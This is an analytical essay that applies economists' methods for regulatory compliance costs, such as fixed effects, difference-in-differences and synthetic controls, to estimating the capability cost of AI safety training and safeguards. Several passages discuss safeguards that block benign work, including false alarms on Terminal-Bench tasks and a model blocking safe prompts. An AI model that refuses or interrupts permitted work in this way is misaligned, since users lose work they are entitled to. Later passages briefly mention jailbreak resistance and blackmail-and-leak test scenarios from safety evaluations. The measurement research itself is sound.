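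In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more finely. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Before the starting point, a model saw only text rated safe. After it, the data also included examples of refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. Models given this added data from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven capability tests. Those given it from 20% or 60% of the way through averaged 36.7% and 35.6%, and those never given it averaged 36.1%.

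An earlier start therefore didn't reduce capability and may have slightly increased it. Almost all of the difference between starting at the beginning and never starting comes from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the model that started at the beginning scored 12.7% and the one that never started scored 6.0%. Their averages on the other six tests were 41.3% and 41.1%. The rewritten pages may have contained facts that the safe-only text lacked. Some of the tests could hardly have revealed a loss. For example, all four models scored between 19.7% and 22.9% on a commonsense test with five options per question, about what guessing would give.

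This experiment compares safety programmes with each other. No model trained on the ordinary, unfiltered text, so the experiment can't measure how much the whole approach reduces capability. The best time to start a safety programme depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, models that started after 20% or 60% of training were often the safest. A search method that steers away from harmful text worked best with models that had started at the beginning.

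### Predicting the cost of each task

The experiments so far measure costs after the fact. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a way to predict them from the model's internal activity before safety training begins. The theory assumes that a model represents safety and each skill as directions in a space with *d* dimensions. Let **v** be the safety direction and **c**ᵢ the direction that improves skill *i* fastest, both with length 1. The tax rate for that skill is

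τᵢ = ⟨**v**, **c**ᵢ⟩² = cos² αᵢ

where αᵢ is the angle between them. If the directions are at right angles, the rate is zero and training can make the model safer without affecting the skill. The closer they are to lying along the same line, the closer the rate gets to 1.

Training can move the model only a limited distance *B*. For a given change in skill Δ*C*, the largest possible gain in safety is

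Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

The largest safety gain that leaves the skill unchanged (Δ*C* = 0) is *B* sin α. At an angle of 60 degrees, the tax rate is 0.25, and a developer could still get 87% of the maximum safety gain without changing the skill.

Squaring the inner product removes its sign, though. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a tax rate of 0.25, but by Young's definitions, moving a distance of 1 in the safety direction improves the skill by 0.5 at 60 degrees and worsens it by 0.5 at 120. The tax rate therefore predicts how strongly safety training will affect a skill, but not whether it will improve or worsen it. Tests of the theory should keep the unsquared inner product, which plays the same role as the inner product of gradients in Sun and colleagues' formula.

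The theory also predicts how capability loss changes with model size. Some overlap between safety and a skill might exist only because a small model has to pack many features into few dimensions. For two directions chosen at random, the expected tax rate is 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, so doubling *d* halves the rate. Other overlap might come from the skills themselves. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling what a reader believes, so a larger model wouldn't separate them. If this is right, capability loss should shrink towards zero on some tasks as models grow, but level off above zero on others.

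Young reports no experiments. Young shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, including the large reasoning losses that Huang and colleagues observed, but doesn't count them as evidence because many other theories would fit them too.

The rewriting experiment is harder to explain with the formula. The starting model, the requests and the intended verdicts stayed the same, so the angle between safety and reasoning should have too, yet the loss fell from 39 points to 9. The formula describes the best possible trade-off, and a training run can do much worse by moving the model in directions unrelated to safety. A prediction that ignores the wording of the training data will miss that part of the loss.

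A fair test would combine the theory with a placebo arm. Before any safety training, researchers would measure the inner product for perhaps 20 tasks and publish the predicted order of losses and gains. They would then train the safety and placebo arms and check whether the differences between them followed that order. Repeating this across several sizes of one model family would test the prediction about scale. If the theory predicted the placebo arm's changes from the starting model just as well, its predictions would reflect which skills are fragile under any fine-tuning rather than which ones conflict with safety.

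## How do economists measure the cost of complying with a regulation?

Economists can't run the same factory both with and without a pollution rule, just as outsiders can't retrain a released model with its safety data left out. Economists can compare regulated factories with unregulated ones, but the regulated ones are often older or in dirtier industries. They can also ask firms what they spend on compliance, but the firms' answers may be far from the true cost.

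Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, illustrate the second problem with an imaginary survey question. To report the true cost, a plant manager would start with direct outlays, subtract any savings elsewhere in the plant, including those from inventions the rule prompted, and add the costs of less flexible operation, forgone investments and managers' time. Few firms could work this out. The US Census Bureau's actual survey, which ran from 1973 to 1994, covered little beyond direct outlays.

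Even direct outlays are hard to isolate. Berman and Bui (1998), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, give the example of a plant that replaces an old boiler with a cleaner, more efficient one. The manager has to decide how much of the price to count as pollution control. Refineries sometimes cut pollution by buying better, more expensive crude oil, and the two that Berman and Bui visited left this extra cost out of their reports.

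### Total factor productivity

Economists can avoid relying on these reports by looking at what a plant produces. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all inputs combined:

log TFP = log(output) − Σ *w*ⱼ log(inputⱼ)

The inputs are labour, capital, materials and energy, and each input's weight *w*ⱼ is its share of costs. If a plant makes 2% less from the same inputs, its TFP falls by about 2%.

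A pollution rule can lower TFP by making a plant buy inputs that don't increase its output. At a steel plant, a device that cleans chimney gases counts as capital and a compliance officer counts as labour, but neither increases steel production. TFP excludes cleaner air from output, so it can show what a rule costs the plant but not whether the rule is worthwhile.

### Does a reported dollar cost a dollar?

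If firms report their spending accurately, and pollution control produces nothing they can sell, each reported dollar should reduce productivity by the equivalent of a dollar. Gray and Shadbegian (1995), in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity*, tested this on American paper mills, oil refineries and steel mills from 1979 to 1990. In simplified form, the test is

log TFPᵢ = *a* − *b* × (pollution control cost / total cost)ᵢ + errorᵢ

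where *i* is a plant and *b* = 1 means that a reported dollar costs a dollar. Comparing plants with one another, they found that an extra dollar of pollution control went with $1.74 of lost productivity in paper mills, $1.35 in refineries and $3.28 in steel mills. Taken literally, steel mills' reports missed more than two thirds of the true cost.

The relationship became smaller and statistically insignificant when Gray and Shadbegian looked at changes within each plant over time. If hidden costs explained the original result, each increase in a plant's reported spending should have lowered its productivity by more than the amount of the increase.

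Comparing plants gives the true cost only if those that spend more on pollution control would otherwise be as productive as the rest. Suppose a new mill spends $1 million on pollution control and $50 million on everything else, while an old mill with the same output spends $3 million and $54 million. Each extra dollar of pollution control goes with two extra dollars of other costs, so it appears to cost $3 in total. But the old mill's other costs may be higher only because its machines are old. If a new rule made it spend another $1 million on pollution control and its other costs stayed at $54 million, the true cost of the rule would be $1 million, not $3 million.

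### Fixed effects

Economists deal with permanent differences like the age of the old mill by giving each plant its own constant, called a fixed effect. The estimate then depends only on changes within plants. (In a study of language models, each base model could have its own constant.) The equation that Morgenstern and colleagues used is, in simplified form,

log *P*ᵢₜ = *c*ᵢ + *d*ₜ + *f*(output, input prices) + β × (*R*ᵢₜ / *P*ᵢₜ) + errorᵢₜ

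Here *R* is plant *i*'s reported environmental spending in year *t*, and *P* is its cost of producing everything else. Each plant has its own constant, *c*ᵢ, and each year has its own, *d*ₜ. If β is 0, reported spending is accurate. If it is 0.5, each reported dollar comes with 50 cents of hidden cost, and if it is −1, savings elsewhere cancel the whole dollar.

They estimated the equation with plant constants and again with one constant for all plants, called a pooled model. Adding 1 to β gives the total cost of an extra reported dollar:

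| Industry | Pooled | With plant fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | $0.92 | $0.38 |
| Plastics | $0.87 | $1.38 |
| Petroleum refining | $2.56 | $1.59 |
| Steel | $2.98 | $0.93 |
| Weighted average | $1.57 | $0.73 |

Steel firms appear to report only a third of their compliance costs in the pooled model, but about the right amount in the fixed-effect model. Morgenstern and colleagues prefer the fixed-effect estimates because age, location and management can raise both pollution spending and other costs. They describe the pooled estimates as uniformly higher, but plastics is an exception. The fixed-effect estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 27 to 70 cents, and only the one for paper differs significantly from a dollar.

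Fixed effects remove only the differences between plants that stay the same over time. If a new manager installs cleaner equipment and also runs the plant better, the estimated effect of the equipment will include the effect of the better management. Fixed effects also don't correct an equation that doesn't suit the industry. In car manufacturing, the fixed-effect estimate implies that each dollar of reported compliance spending costs more than $20, and Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that their model doesn't fit some of the industries that spend less.

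Gray and Shadbegian have a reason to prefer the pooled estimates. A plant's spending varies much less from year to year than spending varies between plants, so reporting errors may make up a larger share of the year-to-year changes. Random errors usually pull an estimate towards zero. Morgenstern and colleagues reply that their average β is negative, so correcting for such errors would increase the estimated overstatement of costs. That reply doesn't apply to plastics and petroleum, where β is positive and errors could be hiding some of the cost. It also requires the two cost figures to come from separate records. If *P* is total cost minus reported spending, any amount wrongly added to *R* is also subtracted from *P*, which pushes β towards −1 and creates a false saving.

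The dispute remains open. A later Census Bureau working paper, *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity* (2013), studied paper mills and refineries from 1974 to 2000 and found that reported spending couldn't explain all the productivity they lost to regulation. It concludes that firms consistently under-report this spending.

### Difference-in-differences with county pollution rules

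Another approach ignores reported spending and uses the rule itself. Difference-in-differences compares how regulated and unregulated plants change over the same period:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

If a paper mill's productivity falls by 4% after a county tightens its rules, while productivity at an unregulated furniture factory nearby falls by 1%, the estimated effect of the rules is a loss of 3 percentage points. This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the new rules, productivity at both plants would have changed by the same percentage, even if it started at different levels.

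*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) applied this idea to nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, the US government decides each year whether each county meets federal standards for four air pollutants. When a county fails the standard for a pollutant, plants in industries that emit a lot of it face tougher rules. For example, a plant that expands must achieve the lowest possible emissions regardless of cost. Other plants in the county are largely unaffected, and heavy polluters in counties that pass face laxer standards.

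Their equation is, in simplified form,

log TFPᵢₜ = *c*ᵢ + controls + β₁ polluterᵢₜ + β₂ failingᵢₜ + β₃ (polluterᵢₜ × failingᵢₜ) + errorᵢₜ

where "polluter" and "failing" are 1 if the description applies to the plant or its county and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₂ absorbs whatever affects all plants in failing counties, such as a local recession. The effect of the regulation is β₃, the additional change for heavy polluters. Because each plant has its own constant, this estimate comes from counties that changed status.

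Greenstone and colleagues found that regulation lowered surviving polluters' productivity by 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Finer controls for industry and region raised the estimated loss to 4.4%, but many of those runs failed because they were too demanding for the Census Bureau's computers, so the rest of the study used the simpler version. Leaving out plants that had switched industries lowered the estimate to 1.6%.

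The effects varied widely around the average, by industry and by pollutant. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17%, while paper mills gained 2.5%. Ozone rules had the largest negative effect, and carbon monoxide rules were associated with a gain, mainly in oil refining. Losses also built up over time. In a smaller sample of plants with at least three years of operation, the loss was 1.7% when Greenstone and colleagues counted only the current year's rules and 3.1% when they included the previous two years.

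The parallel trends assumption would fail if a county missed the standard because its polluting plants were unusually busy. Their productivity might then have fallen even without the rule, and researchers would wrongly attribute the drop to it. Greenstone and colleagues note that many counties failed partly because of the weather. Almost the entire Northeast missed the ozone standard at some point, partly because winds carried pollution there from the Ohio Valley. The assumption is therefore more credible for those counties, but this doesn't establish that it holds for the rest.

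### Correcting for prices and closures

The 2.6% loss is probably too low because Greenstone and colleagues measured output by revenue. If a regulated plant makes less but charges more for it, its revenue hides part of the loss:

change in revenue productivity = change in physical productivity + change in price

The census records how many cubic yards each ready-mixed concrete plant sells, so changes in price can be separated from changes in physical productivity. Regulated plants' revenue productivity fell by only 0.6%, but their prices rose by 2.7%. Their physical productivity therefore fell by 3.3%, although this estimate isn't statistically significant.

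For manufacturing as a whole, they used records of prices and productivity in 459 industries. An industry's prices typically rose by 0.35% for every 1% fall in productivity, so only 65% of a physical loss appeared in revenue. Dividing 2.6% by 0.65 gives a corrected loss of 4.0%. This assumes that firms pass on the cost of regulation at the same rate as other costs, but the concrete plants passed on far more.

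The estimate also leaves out plants that shut down, which may be the ones regulation hurt most. Heavy polluters were 0.4 percentage points more likely to close in a given year when their county failed, compared with an average closure rate of about 3.7%. Because nobody can observe how productive a closed plant would have been, Greenstone and colleagues assumed that all closed plants would have had below-median changes in productivity, and calculated how much lower the median would be with them included. If 6% of plants closed, they took the survivors' 44th percentile as the median for all plants.

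This survival correction came to 0.7 or 0.8 points. Adding 0.8 to 4.0 gives the study's final estimate, a 4.8% loss, which is equivalent to about $21 billion a year or 8.8% of manufacturing profits. (The paper's conclusion describes a different order, in which the survival correction comes before the division by 0.65. That would give about 5.1%.)

The survival correction looks too large. If 6 out of 100 plants close, all from below the median, 44 of the 94 survivors are still below it, so the original median is near the survivors' 47th percentile. Using the 44th percentile instead nearly doubles the correction. Plants also close where the rules are lax, and a difference-in-differences already cancels the bias that both groups share, so only the extra closures under strict rules matter. Lee likewise trimmed only the extra workers in his study of job training. Extra closures are about a tenth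 of the total here, so the 4.0% estimate is better supported than the 4.8% estimate.

### The Los Angeles refineries

Berman and Bui compared refineries around Los Angeles with refineries elsewhere. Between 1979 and 1992, the Los Angeles refineries had to meet 11 local air pollution regulations, among the strictest in the country, that the others didn't face. Each regulation led to about $3 million of investment per plant when it took effect and another $5 million when it became stricter.

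Berman and Bui measured productivity in physical quantities, valuing each type of crude oil and fuel at the same price everywhere. The Los Angeles refineries were less productive than the national average by this measure. They looked more productive than average at the prices they actually paid and charged, probably because they bought cheap Californian and Alaskan oil.

| Productivity at common prices | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
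|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| All California | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| United States | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.12 |

From 1987 to 1992, when spending on pollution control was high, the difference-in-differences is

(1.10 − 1.07) − (1.12 − 1.14) = 0.05

That is a gain of 5 percentage points for Los Angeles. Spending on pollution control was about 2% of output, so if that spending had produced nothing useful, productivity should have fallen by about 2 points.

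The gain has a standard error of 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 19, so it doesn't rule out the 2-point loss. Berman and Bui answer that the comparison from 1982 to 1992 also shows a 5-point gain and has no sampling error, because it covers nearly every refinery in the country. But a complete count can't establish parallel trends, since Los Angeles refineries might have caught up without the rules.

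The estimated effect also depends on the comparison region. California's refineries as a whole gained 7 points from 1987 to 1992, which implies that those outside Los Angeles gained more than those inside. The estimate is therefore negative when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of the state, but it turns positive again if the comparison starts in 1982. The 1987 figures are the least reliable, because about 40% of the data on refinery inputs were missing that year. Berman and Bui's results cast doubt on treating all reported spending as a loss, but they are too uncertain to establish a gain.

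### The Porter hypothesis

The Porter hypothesis is the idea that regulation can make firms more productive. Michael Porter proposed it in 1991. In a later paper with van der Linde, which Morgenstern and colleagues quote, he argued that environmental standards can push firms to innovate, and that the savings may cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. Managers and engineers told Berman and Bui that this had happened in Los Angeles, where complying with the rules had led refineries to redesign their processes. Some began generating electricity from waste gases, for example.

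Berman and Bui offer two reasons why refineries elsewhere hadn't copied a profitable redesign without being required to. One is that Los Angeles refineries sell mostly to a local market where their competitors face the same rules, so the high capital costs put none of them at a disadvantage. The other is that plants elsewhere may prefer to wait until someone else has tested the equipment and future rules are clearer. If so, waiting is sensible, and a rule that forces a plant to invest early makes it take a risk, even if the equipment turns out to work well.

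Critics also object to the evidence. An often-cited 1993 study found that American states with strict environmental laws had stronger economies, but it didn't control for many other influences on growth. Other support comes from case studies of individual plants, which may not be typical. Morgenstern and colleagues report that most economists are unsympathetic to Porter's claims.

Morgenstern and colleagues' average estimate of 73 cents per reported dollar is consistent with a partial offset or none, but clearly not with a full offset, which would make regulation free. Greenstone and colleagues likewise conclude that their data contradict claims that environmental regulation costs manufacturers nothing or benefits them.

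The paper industry is the most promising case for the Porter hypothesis, with a cost of only 38 cents per reported dollar in one study and a 2.5% productivity gain in the other. But that gain is in revenue productivity, so some or all of it could come from higher paper prices.

### What a loophole reveals

Firms' choices can also reveal their costs. If a company passes up a way of complying that would cost $50, its own method probably costs less. Economists call this inference revealed preference. *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) uses it to estimate what American fuel-economy standards cost carmakers.

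The standards set a minimum average fuel economy for each carmaker's new vehicles. A loophole gave extra credit for vehicles that could run on ethanol as well as petrol, rating them as far more economical than they really were. A carmaker could therefore comply by fitting ethanol equipment or by improving actual fuel economy, for instance with smaller cars or better engines. A profit-maximising firm uses more of whichever method is cheaper until

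marginal cost of the loophole = marginal cost of real improvement

Outsiders can't easily observe the right-hand side, but they can estimate the left:

cost per vehicle = cost of equipping one vehicle × share of vehicles to equip

where the share is how many vehicles need the equipment to raise the credited average by one mile per gallon. According to Klier and Linn (2011), in *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards and the Market for New Vehicles*, the equipment typically costs $100 to $200. If it costs $150 and one vehicle in ten needs it, one mile per gallon costs $15 per vehicle, averaged over everything the firm sells.

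Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers $9 to $27 per vehicle. An earlier version of the paper, Anderson and Sallee (2009), compares a similar estimate with the fine for missing the standard, $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon. The fine is a plausible upper limit on the cost of complying, because a carmaker facing higher costs could pay the fine instead. Some other methods give much higher figures. Klier and Linn cite a 1991 study that put the cost at $100 to $200 per vehicle, but it assumed that carmakers could comply only by adjusting prices to sell more of their economical models.

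The loophole method needs neither an unregulated comparison group nor an honest report of spending. It does need four conditions, which Klier and Linn summarise:

- The standard actually constrains the firm, and the firm uses the loophole to meet it.
- The firm fits the equipment to some of its vehicles but not all.
- The firm hasn't used up the credits the law allows.
- Buyers place no value on being able to use ethanol.

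A firm that had run out of vehicles to equip or credits to claim could not switch to the loophole, even if real improvements cost more. If buyers would pay extra for the equipment, its net cost to the firm would be less than its price. Anderson and Sallee found that neither was the case for the major American carmakers in the years they studied.

Their estimate covers carmakers' costs but not drivers' losses, such as having to buy a less powerful car. It is also a marginal cost, so scaling it up wouldn't give the cost of the whole programme or of a much tighter standard. The estimate is low partly because the loophole exists. Without the loophole, carmakers would have to improve real fuel economy further, and each additional mile per gallon would probably cost more than the last.

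## Which economic designs work when the model cannot be retrained?

Outsiders who lack the helpful-only version of a released model can use designs from economics that replace the missing version with something they can observe, such as another model, another topic or an earlier checkpoint. Some of these designs are usable now, but others need a kind of variation that nobody has yet found in language models.

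### Fixed effects for base models

Many developers fine-tune the same few open base models, which suits fixed effects. The treated units are fine-tuned models whose training included safety data, and the comparison units are models fine-tuned from the same base without it. For a model *i* built on base *b*,

scoreᵢ = *c*(*b*) + β × safetyᵢ + errorᵢ

where *c*(*b*) is a separate constant for each base model, and safety is 1 for treated models and 0 for the rest. The capability cost is −β. The design assumes that the two groups would have scored the same on average without the safety data. This would fail if developers who take the trouble to add safety data also use better instruction data, because their models' higher scores could hide a loss.

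Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) show how much the base model matters in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They analyzed over 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publishes scores on six benchmarks, and treated the base model as a common confounder because it influences every ability of the models built on it. Three underlying factors accounted for almost all the variation in scores. But models built on Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 0.5B had different patterns of strengths from models built on five other common bases.

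For four of those five bases, the researchers fitted a causal graph that runs from general problem-solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. If the graph is right, safety training that makes a model worse at following instructions could also lower its mathematics score. This link was about twice as strong in Qwen as in Llama models, so a single β for all base models would average over different effects.

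Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models directly on IFEval, the instruction-following test. In this table, each cell gives the percentage score of the base model, then of the version tuned only on IFEval, then the average for instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard:

| Base model | BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46, 49, 51 | 33, 32, 30 | 5, 5, 11 |
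| Qwen2.5 7B | 54, 55, 52 | 32, 33, 30 | 23, 28, 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61, 63, 64 | 40, 36, 32 | 29, 32, 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53, 52, 59 | 36, 33, 34 | 13, 12, 17 |

The mathematics scores only partly support the graph. Tuning on IFEval raised Llama 3 8B's instruction-following score from 12% to 50% but left its mathematics score at 5%.

GPQA scores were lower in the instruction-tuned models for all four bases, but this may not mean that safety training reduced capability. Half of the 8-point fall for Qwen2.5 14B also appeared after tuning on IFEval alone, which has nothing to do with safety. Several of the scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions.

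Controlling for the base model can change the sign of an estimate. When Jin and colleagues fitted one curve of BBH scores against pretraining compute, fine-tuned models came out 1.7 points below untuned ones. Compared with their own base models, instruction-tuned versions scored higher in three of four cases. The two comparisons cover different models, so only the signs are comparable.

The method can't isolate the effect of safety tuning with these data. None of the six benchmarks measures safety, and the leaderboard scores don't show which models were trained on safety examples. Someone would have to label the models by reading their documentation, where it exists. Jin and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of fine-tuning separately for each base model and suggest matching similar models as a next step. Matching could reduce the bias from better instruction data, but only if the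 documentation describes those data too.

### Difference-in-differences across topics

A tester can also make the comparison within a single model. Safety training should affect performance on questions about dangerous microbes more than on questions about baker's yeast, so questions close to the topics the safety rules cover can serve as the treated group and remote questions as the comparison group. The estimate is the change in performance from base model to assistant on the close questions, minus the change on the remote ones.

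Here is an invented example. The helpful-only row would normally be unavailable:

| | Near the safety rules | Remote from them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 62 |
| Assistant | 61 | 68 |
| Change | +1 | +6 |
| Helpful-only version | 69 | 71 |
| True capability cost | 8 | 3 |

The difference-in-differences is 1 − 6 = −5, an estimated loss of 5 points. The parallel trends assumption holds because the rest of post-training added 9 points to both groups. But the estimate understates the true loss on near questions by 3 points and provides no information about the loss on remote ones.

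The missing 3 points are the loss common to both groups. If safety training costs *m* points everywhere and another *s* points near the rules, the design estimates

(*m* + *s*) − *m* = *s*

whatever the size of *m*. It could also overstate the loss. If safety training raised remote scores by 2 points and lowered near scores by 3, the estimate would again be 5. The county pollution studies have the same blind spot, since any harm that the rules did to every plant in a county would have cancelled out. Topic comparisons therefore suit a developer deciding where to draw the line on sensitive subjects, but they can't establish that safety training is harmless overall.

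The design is most likely to fail because the model has practised one set of questions more than the other. Post-training often includes a lot of mathematics and code. If the remote questions are algebra problems and the near ones are about viruses, the remote scores would have risen more even without safety training, and the tester would report a loss that safety training didn't cause. The remote questions should be on the same subject as the near ones, in the same format and about as difficult. The matched sets of protein-design prompts in *RefusalBench* are a good example.

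A tester can check the assumption by running the same calculation on two remote topics, such as yeast genetics and plant physiology. If the assumption holds, the result should be close to zero. The design needs only a base model, the assistant trained from it, and well-matched questions, so outsiders can use it today on any open model family with both models published.

### Checkpoints as an event study

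An event study follows one unit over time and tests whether its trend breaks after an event. For a language model, the treated observations are checkpoints saved after the safety data enter training, and the comparison is the trend in earlier checkpoints. Suppose three successive checkpoints score 60, 61 and 62, and the next one, saved after the safety data enter, scores 60. If the trend had continued, the score would have been 63, so the estimated loss is 3 points. Comparing only the last two checkpoints would give a loss of 2.

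This assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time, but something else nearly always does. Even Olmo 3's published stages mix safety examples with other data. A new stage can also bring a new training objective and learning rate, either of which can change scores. More frequent checkpoints within a stage wouldn't help if the developer had shuffled the safety examples evenly through it.

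Checkpoints from an ordinary pipeline therefore lack a clean event. A developer could create one with little extra effort by withholding the safety data until a known step and publishing the checkpoints from before and after it.

### Synthetic controls built from other models

When no single untreated unit resembles the treated one, economists sometimes build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several untreated units, with weights chosen to match the treated unit's past. The treated unit would be a safety-trained model, and the "donors" would be models without safety training:

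estimated Y(0) = Σ *w*ⱼYⱼ

where the weights *w*ⱼ are at least zero and add up to one. Suppose that before safety training a model scores 60, and two possible donors score 58 and 66. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the 60. If the donors later score 64 and 72 after similar post-training without safety data, their weighted average is 66. A score of 63 for the safety-trained model would then mean a loss of 3 points.

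The design assumes that donors that matched the model before safety training would have kept matching it without that training. A single match on one benchmark is weak evidence for this. Few earlier matches can be checked, because a model has only a handful of published checkpoints, while a region or factory may have decades of annual records.

Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5 14B and predicted them from the remaining scores. Their predictions were notably more accurate when they used only models built on that base than when they used the whole leaderboard. Donor models should therefore share the treated model's base if possible.

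Suitable donor models for a synthetic control barely exist. They would need the same sort of post-training as a commercial assistant without the safety part, which would make them helpful-only models. Leading commercial models therefore currently lack a credible comparison group. For small open models, volunteers' fine-tuned versions might serve as donors, provided that someone has checked their training data.

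### Thresholds and instruments

Some rules apply only above a cut-off, such as a grant for students who score at least 70 on an exam. Students who score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so economists can estimate the grant's effect by comparing them, which is called a regression discontinuity design. AI developers apply stricter safeguards to models that cross certain thresholds, so the same design would compare models just above a threshold with models just below it. The design assumes that nobody can choose which side a model lands on.

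That assumption looks weak for language models, because people decide whether a model crosses a threshold by weighing many kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's assessment of its newest model. He agrees that the model shouldn't trigger the company's second biology threshold but asks what result would have triggered it, and he disagrees with Anthropic's decision on an autonomy threshold. Without a numerical cutoff, researchers can't identify which models fall just below the threshold, and each developer has only a few models to compare. Crossing a threshold may also change the safeguards around a model without changing its safety training.

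A developer could apply the same idea to single requests. If a classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off, the developer can compare requests just above and just below it, of which there may be millions. This would give a credible estimate of how much the safeguard reduces performance on borderline requests, but not on others. Outsiders can't see the risk scores, and the estimate would again not measure the effect of training.

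An instrument is something that changes how much safety training a model gets and affects its score in no other way. The weather comes close to this in pollution studies, since wind can push a county over the limit without affecting how well its factories are run. With an instrument that splits models into two groups,

effect per unit of safety training = difference in average score / difference in average safety training

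Nobody yet has a convincing instrument for safety training or a usable threshold. Researchers could compare models covered by a new law with models that aren't. But a law that made developers add safety data would probably also delay releases and change which web pages they keep for pretraining, so it would affect scores through more than safety training. A public scandal about a chatbot has the same problem.

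### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the cleanest matched pair on the market. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest versions again share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable is the treated unit and Mythos is the comparison. Because their weights are identical, comparing them requires the same test conditions but no parallel-trends assumption.

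Earlier versions of the pair show how large the difference in scores can be. The figures for version 5 come from a table compiled by R&D World (2026), and those for version 5.1 are Anthropic's:

| Version and test | Mythos | Fable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| 5, SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| 5, OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
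| 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the last gap reflects tasks where earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The blogger points out that the test's subjects, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, don't include cybersecurity. So the 5.1-point gap seems to come mostly from false alarms.

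A little arithmetic shows what each interruption costs. According to Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 triggered a safeguard, and the weaker model Opus 4.8 took over partway through. If Fable and Mythos did equally well on the other attempts, the success rate on the interrupted ones must have fallen by

3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 percentage points

Opus 4.8 scores 82.7 on the whole test, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the interruptions had been random and Opus had performed as usual, the gap would have been about 1 point. The interrupted tasks may have been hard for Opus, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower performance. Chance may also have contributed.

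Most users probably lose less than this. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). The older gaps may therefore overstate how much capability users lose to the current safeguards.

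None of these gaps includes the cost of safety training, because Mythos has also had that training, so both scores are versions of Y(1). Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 with its safeguards as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. According to the system card passage that paddo quotes, this was because the substitute models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

The carmakers' loophole suggests a way to learn more from the pair. A developer can reduce misuse by training the model or by putting classifiers around it. If it used each method until a little more safety cost the same either way, we could estimate the marginal cost of the training from that of the classifiers. These conditions seem doubtful, though, because classifiers and training don't prevent the same harms, and a company has no reason to measure its costs in benchmark points.

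### Models that never reach the public

Every design that relies on released models has a selection problem, because developers hold some models back. For example, a developer might shelve a model that does badly in internal alignment tests. Outsiders can't include that model in a comparison, just as economists can't measure the productivity of a factory that has closed.

Suppose developers train ten models. Safety training costs five of them 1 point each and the other five 7 points each, for an average of 4. The developers release all of the first five but only two of the others, because the remaining three are too weak to sell once they are safe enough. The average cost among released models is then

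(5 × 1 + 2 × 7) / 7 ≈ 2.7 points

Leaving out models that fail their alignment tests can also bias the estimate of average capability loss upward. A model may fail because it had too little safety training, or training that barely changed it, and such a model may have lost very little capability.

Lee's trimming method could put bounds on this bias, but it requires knowing what share of models developers shelve and how that share depends on safety training, which outsiders don't know. A register of finished but unreleased models, with even a few test scores for each, would make these bounds possible.

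### Why a correlation can't give the cost

Plotting released models' capability against their safety is a fallback when no better comparison is available, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how unreliable the resulting slope can be. They audited four benchmarks of AI agents' safety on up to 22 models, and measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores. They later added models for two further safety tests, bringing the total to 41 from 12 organisations. One tested whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and the other tested whether it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

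Comparing models within one organisation works like a developer fixed effect. Six organisations had enough models for this, and the correlation between capability and safety was positive in some and negative in others. The correlations averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking test and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues say none of this is causal, because each organisation contributed few models and the capability measure may miss skills that agents need.

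A small sample had already misled them once. Among their first seven models, the ones better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

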